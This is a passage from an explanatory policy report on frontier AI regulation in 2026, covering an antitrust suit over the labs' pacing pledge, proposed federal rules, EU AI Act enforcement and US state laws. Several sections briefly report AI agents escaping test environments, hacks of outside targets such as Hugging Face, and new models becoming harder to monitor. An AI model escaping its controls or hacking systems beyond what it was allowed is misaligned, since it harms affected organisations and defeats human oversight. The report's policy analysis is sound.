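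The plaintiffs have an unusual amount of public evidence. Companies in a cartel normally hide their contacts, but these executives expressed their agreement on social media. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the claim as restraining competition by "publicly agreeing". When four rivals say on the same day that progress should be slower, they may also reassure each other that none will take advantage of the rest.

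To win, though, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and rivals who share an opinion have not necessarily made one. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this does not outline any specific policy. The only definite pledge Altman made that day was to admit independent evaluators, which does not limit what OpenAI can develop or sell. None of the public replies set a speed, a starting date or a way to detect cheating. Google's four releases that autumn also look more like competition than restraint. The subscribers would also struggle to calculate what they lost because a better model arrived later than it might have.

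A weak case can still discourage companies from talking to one another. Lawyers who read the complaint may advise executives not to praise a rival's pause, let alone discuss how long their own would last. Eleven days after the suit, the chief executives of three of the four defendants and OpenAI's president signed the Accord, which promises regular meetings. Crowell & Moring warned that these meetings could also raise antitrust concerns.

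### Ways to get permission

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Their positions are compatible, because a company can let in evaluators without consulting its rivals but risks a lawsuit if it agrees with those rivals on a pace.

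The case for a waiver is that fear of antitrust law can keep companies from having conversations that wouldn't harm competition. A company that discovers a new way for models to escape their controls should be able to call its competitors the same day. But discussions of safety can easily turn to release dates, and the companies already have several ways to get some protection.

One option is for developers to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Such a letter would suit a shared testing programme or a system for reporting dangerous incidents. The two agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a letter does not prevent private lawsuits like the one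 brought in September.

Companies can also work through a standards body, or register a joint research venture with the government. Registration limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, and courts must weigh a venture's benefits before ruling it illegal. But the protection for standards covers the standards body, not the companies that take part. The protection for research ventures generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a slowdown would.

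The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the strongest protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. Officials then supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims. Federal emergency officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement on the pace of AI would be a much bolder use of it, but the law's text does not obviously rule one out.

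Trump's signature on the Accord gives no comparable protection. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval did not excuse the companies, because Congress had specified how to get immunity and they had not followed that procedure.

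A law that requires every company to slow down avoids the antitrust problem. If Congress orders each developer to wait 60 days, the companies can comply separately, without an agreement. The law also applies to companies that refused to sign anything, and the government punishes violators, so rivals don't need to organize a boycott. Companies may even campaign for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals to petition the government jointly. They therefore take much less legal risk by asking Congress to impose a delay than by arranging the same delay among themselves.

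On 30 November, OpenAI asked all leading developers to promise not to develop superintelligence they could not control. If its rivals accepted and they all treated the promises as mutual, they would have an agreement not to develop a product, which could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI could instead ask Congress to ban the same product with almost no antitrust risk.

### What the companies want Congress to pass

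During 2026, Amodei's plan shifted from coordination between companies toward legislation. The second step of his September proposal was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on shared standards and agreed limits, with help from their governments. By 30 November he was proposing five principles for a federal law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, and he compared the rules he wants with those for aviation and medicines.

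His first principle would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The third would require developers to host embedded evaluators, somewhat like the supervisors who work inside large banks.

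The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from accelerating. The fifth principle would let an agency stop the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capabilities unless their safeguards had improved to match. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

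These last two principles depart most from the Accord because they limit speed. In Gan's model, a rule that only raised safety spending lost much of its benefit because the labs sped up their research in response.

Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

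OpenAI moved towards binding rules more gradually. Its June blueprint called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models but "not to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September the company said voluntary commitments were no longer adequate and endorsed some state bills it had previously lobbied against, NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports. It now wanted mandatory evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Congress would still have to decide how much authority the evaluators had, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes.

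| Text, all from 2026 | Who examines the models or controls | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nobody outside the company |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Qualified outside testers | A government agency |
| OpenAI's proposal, September | Independent assessors | Left for Congress to decide |
| White House Accord, September | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | Nobody outside the company |
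| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or licensed testers | Regulators, even during training |

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts the first two would have much effect. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. He also expects a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

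The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, would make part of the Accord compulsory. It would require internal risk management, stronger corporate governance and independent outside evaluation, and OpenAI has backed its mandatory reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Congress was still considering the bill in late October, and OpenAI had asked lawmakers to act before they adjourned in December. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

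### Whom the rules would favour

People close to the White House suspect that the companies want regulation to protect their own position. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules meant to restrain them into protection from competitors. He said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. When OpenAI changed its position in September 2026, critics close to the administration repeated the charge, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules that would raise costs for smaller rivals.

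This is a reasonable worry, because the cost of complying does not grow in proportion to a company's size. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A larger company can also afford lobbyists to help write the tests.

Both companies answer that small developers would be exempt. Anthropic's June thresholds would spare nearly all start-ups, and OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. OpenAI also says that the rules should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The exemption protects a company that builds on someone else's model or makes a small one of its own, but it does less for a company that hopes to overtake OpenAI. That company would have to cross the threshold, and would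 then face the full cost while still much smaller than its rivals.

Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt the leading companies most. If the waiting period applies only to a model well beyond the best existing one, the leader has to wait while its followers catch up. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the damage they cause in any way, and says obeying the new rules should not shield them from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own benefit would probably ask for protection from lawsuits first.

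Competitors abroad are a harder problem because, by Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waiting periods add up to about six months, the lower end of that lead, though each would delay only the research that uses the new model. Amodei wants to combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, so that Chinese developers slow down too.

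Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds in his fifth principle, so those officials would also choose the thresholds and thereby decide which companies had to stop.

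## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

In 2026, American developers were asking Congress for a law on frontier models, but they already had to obey one in Europe. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, but one chapter covers the models themselves. That chapter's duties for developers took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

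### How the Act binds a company with no office in Europe

A business does not need to be established in the EU to be subject to the Act, as Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act* points out. The Act applies to a company whose staff, computers and legal seat are all in California once it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The company can do this by selling access over the internet, publishing weights that Europeans can download, or building the model into a chatbot it offers in Europe.

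The company must appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office. Developers of free, open models do not need one unless the model falls into the Act's highest risk class. If the company breaks the rules, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

The company can escape the Act only by giving up its European customers, because moving its head office from California to Singapore would not change its obligations. In the first version of the two-firm example, a firm earns 6 if both firms are careful and 9 if it rushes alone. If a share *e* of its profit comes from Europe, a firm that leaves Europe and rushes everywhere else earns 9(1 − *e*). This is less than 6 only if *e* exceeds one third. If Europe supplied a fifth of its profit, the firm would still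 gain by leaving, because it would earn 7.2. In the stag hunt, a firm with a careful rival never gains by leaving, because rushing alone earns only 5 even with its European customers.

Withdrawing a model from sale does not always remove the danger either, because a model never offered in Europe can still break into a European company's computers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It exempts certain models used only internally, but adds that models in the highest risk class should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could contest this, because a preamble guides interpretation but does not create duties by itself.

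### Duties for all models and for the largest

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Its developer must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of free, open models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models are in the highest class.

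That class consists of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this total in 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

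Training computation is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect guide to it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters a model uses at each step, times the number of word fragments in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion word fragments for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 competed with leading American models when it appeared in December 2024. The Commission can still put such a model in the highest class because of its capabilities or number of users, but it then has to justify that decision itself.

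Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find faults, and they must assess and reduce its systemic risks. According to Help Net Security, these risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and intrusion.

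None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop its next AI model. The labs in Gan's model responded to such rules by speeding up their research. Real developers could do the same unless the Commission restricts an AI model because it judges the risks too high.

### A voluntary code backed by a binding law

The four duties are broad, and a developer may not know how much testing would satisfy them. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The drafting took nine months, according to a statement by the safety chapter's chairs reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

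The safety chapter sets out procedures for meeting the duties. A signatory writes a safety framework, applies it to each model, and sends the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market. It generally must also use independent outside evaluators. After a serious incident, it must make a first report within a fixed number of days, such as two if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

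Companies choose whether to sign the code, but their duties under the Act apply either way. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. This will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign must show compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the code, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

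This arrangement addresses a weakness of the pledges in Han and colleagues' models, where a developer that declines to pledge can take risks without penalty. A developer that declines to sign the European code must still meet its legal duties in another way, and the law also applies to companies that sign the code and then break it.

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, along with many smaller European firms. Meta, Nvidia and Apple are absent from the list, as are the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

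Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. By not signing, Meta avoided the code's detailed procedures, such as the report to the AI Office before each release. But it has to persuade the Commission that whatever it does instead is adequate, without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept.

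xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter, which it called overreach. It now has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, as the Commission's page notes. For safety it has the same legal certainty as OpenAI or Google. This is a more interesting choice than Meta's, because xAI had weakened its own safety framework in 2025 and still accepted an outside standard for safety. Since the duties behind that chapter bound it anyway, signing may have cost it little.

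It is not yet clear whether signing the code benefits a company. By early December 2026, the Commission was publicly pursuing only OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, and both had signed the entire code. Signing clearly did not protect them from questions. However, the Commission was responding to their accidents, and it may have sent Meta many requests that neither side has disclosed.

### The first four months of enforcement

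Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order developers to correct faults, and fine them. It can also restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

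Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a single fine. This is plausible for a frontier developer too, because a suspension would let rivals take its European customers, while a fine would come out of past earnings.

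The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) give the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

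Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the rules for models are different. Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding, and a developer that does not comply, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine.

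*ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, on the Bulgarian site Таралеж, reports that some of the requests went to Chinese companies. If so, the Act has reached developers that published no safety framework after Seoul and had no part in the White House Accord. The Commission has not said whether the Chinese companies replied.

The Commission dealt with the summer's hacks separately. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wanted to know how many incidents had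 occurred and which had affected Europe. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. At that point, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction under the Act's rules for models.

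Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and a developer cannot assume that an old breach is safe from a fine. Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose one. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But in a market where a company's lead lasts months, a fine that arrives after several years may do little to stop it from rushing now.

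Political pressure may also weaken enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the Act is enforced for years. On Bloomberg's timetable, the Commission would open its first formal case near the end of that period.

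### What the AI Office can find out

Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture, partly because companies do not always know what their own agents have been doing. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

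A duty to report therefore gives regulators limited information, because fining a company for hiding incidents it knows about does not help it discover those it has missed. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, similarly object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

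The Commission has also had difficulty getting access to models. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Both companies' decisions were voluntary at the time. Since August the Commission has been able to require access for an evaluation, and it would be a serious failure of the Act if the Commission still had less access than the British institute, which has no such power.

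Engineers and contractors can also report breaches to the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, according to Help Net Security. Members of the public can complain about AI systems but not about breaches of the duties for models. The anonymous inbox is probably the most useful of these channels for reporting dangerous work inside a laboratory, since customers would rarely see anything wrong.

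### Whether the Act covers an accident during testing

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on when a developer's duties begin. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Act does not cover the summer's accidents, because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

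The Commission has two replies. First, the exemption applies before a model enters the market, so it may not cover further tests of a model already on sale in Europe. Second, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

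The Commission favours the wider reading in its 2025 guidelines. It says a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and it expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout that life. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the companies could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The court's ruling would matter more than the amount of the fine, because under the narrow reading the Act would begin to apply only after much of the danger had passed.

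### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

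It left in place the duties for general-purpose models and the date from which the Commission could enforce them. Developers already had until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There was evidence that the authorities were not. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, though the deadline had been the previous August. The rules for models did not depend on national authorities, since the AI Office enforces them directly.

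In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had called for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The EU refused to pause the rules for those models, and Mistral signed the code that July. The first serious attempt to relax the Act therefore left the rules for frontier developers in place but relaxed the rules that affect far more European businesses.

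### AI products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies often warn that European rules will drive them away. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the code. Products that companies have withheld from the EU are better evidence of the effect of regulation than these warnings, but most of the well-known cases involve other laws.

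| Product | What happened in Europe | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its US launch | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | Launch paused in June 2024; a limited version arrived in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after its US launch in October 2024 | Competition |
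| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences from September 2024 excluded people and companies based in the EU | Privacy, according to Meta |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy | Regulator ordered a block in January 2025 | Privacy |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months after its US launch | None clearly identified |

All of these cases began before the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though a company might still have held a product back because it expected those duties. Meta at first blamed Europe's regulatory environment in general for withholding its Llama models, but it told Axios in 2024 that its problem was training on Europeans' data under EU privacy law, not the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products.

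The companies' explanations are not neutral, since a firm that dislikes a law benefits from blaming it for a missing product. Even so, the table gives little support to the claim that the AI Act's safety duties have kept frontier models out of Europe. Most of the delays were short, and the companies eventually found a way to comply in every case except the Llama licences and DeepSeek.

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners everywhere, to reduce the risk of misuse. European authorities could not get access to it in spring 2026, but Europeans were in the same position as most Americans, so Mythos is not a more recent example.

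When Italy's privacy authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores on 29 January 2025, after the authority's first request for information and a day before it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. App stores could give a regulator some leverage over a developer abroad, because Apple and Google can stop offering an app without the developer's cooperation. A model whose weights anyone can download is much harder to withdraw, because copies stay on other people's computers.

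### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The term describes how EU rules can change what companies do worldwide without agreements with other governments. A company that must meet the European standard to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere. Apple, for example, switched its new iPhones to a USB-C socket in all countries in 2023, ahead of an EU rule on common chargers. Bradford distinguishes this from a second effect, in which other governments copy the European law.

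She gives five conditions for the first effect. The market must be large, and the regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. Those rules must be stricter than others, since a company that obeys the strictest standard usually satisfies the rest. They must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to capital. Finally, the company's conduct must be indivisible, meaning that following one standard in Europe and another elsewhere is impractical or too expensive.

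The EU has about 450 million people, who do not move away when a regulation changes. The Act's duties for models had no equivalent in US federal law by the end of 2026. The Commission's formal powers are extensive, but its difficulties in learning about incidents and getting access to models raise doubts about the second condition.

Indivisibility is the most complicated condition, because it holds for only some of a developer's work. A company trains a frontier model once for the whole world, and protecting the European copy of the weights would make little sense if the American copy were left open to theft. Test results also apply to a model wherever people use it. So if the Act makes a company improve its security or testing, everyone should benefit.

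A company can easily release a model in some places and not others. It can block European users, exclude them in a licence, or launch in the United States first, as the withheld products show. It can also use a new model internally without selling it anywhere. If the Commission delayed a release, the delay would therefore probably apply only in Europe, even if the testing that led to it was useful worldwide. The company could still launch the model in the United States and use it in research on the next model.

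Changes in developers' conduct are hard to attribute clearly to the Act. Most frontier developers now have safety frameworks, but many had published theirs before the Act's duties for models began. OpenAI announced its first training pause of 2026 on 18 August, six days before the earliest date given for the AI Office's requests. The requests therefore cannot have prompted it, although the company knew that enforcement had begun.

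Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* draws a closer connection in the staged release of Mythos, since European guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access for vetted users. But Anthropic had its own reasons to restrict the model and had promised to delay unsafe deployments long before the code existed. The release would therefore probably have happened without a Brussels effect, although it is consistent with one.

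The incident reports to the AI Office are better evidence. The law required OpenAI and Anthropic to send them, and at least some concerned American companies' hacks of targets outside Europe. But more than 30 developers had not published adequate training-data summaries a year after the duty to publish them began. Writing a summary is less of a burden than delaying a model, so this suggests that many companies were waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the rule.

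Other countries have copied parts of the Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative and uses a computing threshold for its safety duties. But its threshold is ten times as high as the EU's and its largest fine is about $20,000, so the Korean law is likely to have little direct effect on frontier developers. Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* predicts that the European law will become a benchmark far beyond Europe, as the EU's privacy law did.

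The Commission is seeking a global agreement on AI rather than relying on companies to carry its rules abroad. It renewed that push after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Uuk. Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur. She also warned that competitive pressure may lead some companies to release products they have not tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

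## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December 2026, but California, New York and Illinois had. California acted first, and it has unusual leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there. Its first attempt, SB 1047, failed in 2024 amid warnings that developers would leave the state.

### SB 1047 and the threats to leave

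State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to report safety incidents to a new state office. It would also have required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury.

Legislators later removed the perjury clause and the new office. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to be able to shut them down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power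 used in training, which would be $100 million for a $1 billion training run. The limit for a repeat violation was 30 percent.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based. Amodei also dismissed talk of moving headquarters as a negotiating ploy.

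A company would therefore not have escaped the bill by moving its offices to Texas if it kept selling to Californians. It would also have had to give up those customers, about one in nine Americans. In the first version of the two-firm example, a firm that gave up a ninth of its profit in order to rush would still earn 8, compared with 6 if both firms were careful. So a company could have had reason to carry out its threat to leave, but only if the move, including the loss of engineers who stayed behind, cost less than 2.

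Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. In his veto message, Newsom argued instead that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may have been considering the possibility that they would leave.

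Investors have not left California since. An August 2026 report put the year's AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A milder law was in force by then, so the figure is weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have done. It is better evidence against the warning from CCIA, a technology trade group, that the later California and New York bills would "propel innovation elsewhere". But the same money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so legislators may worry more about any future threat to leave.

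### Three laws on one template

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It relies mainly on disclosure and does not ban the release of dangerous models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and does not prescribe particular standards. These are risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

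Every developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

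New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing the same core template. The Illinois law takes effect in two waves, according to Wilson Sonsini, and Latham & Watkins lists its penalties. Particle News reported a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in Illinois, but it was describing the bill before the governor signed it.

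| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; summarize risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; give staff an internal channel for concerns |
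| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, and notice to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
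| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions away before she signed.

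All three laws are market-access rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, effectively every major frontier developer in the world. However, the states' computing threshold is ten times the EU's. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the states' threshold, so a Chinese company that trains with as little computing power as DeepSeek did could sell a competitive model in all three states without falling under their laws. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

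### Who would audit the developers

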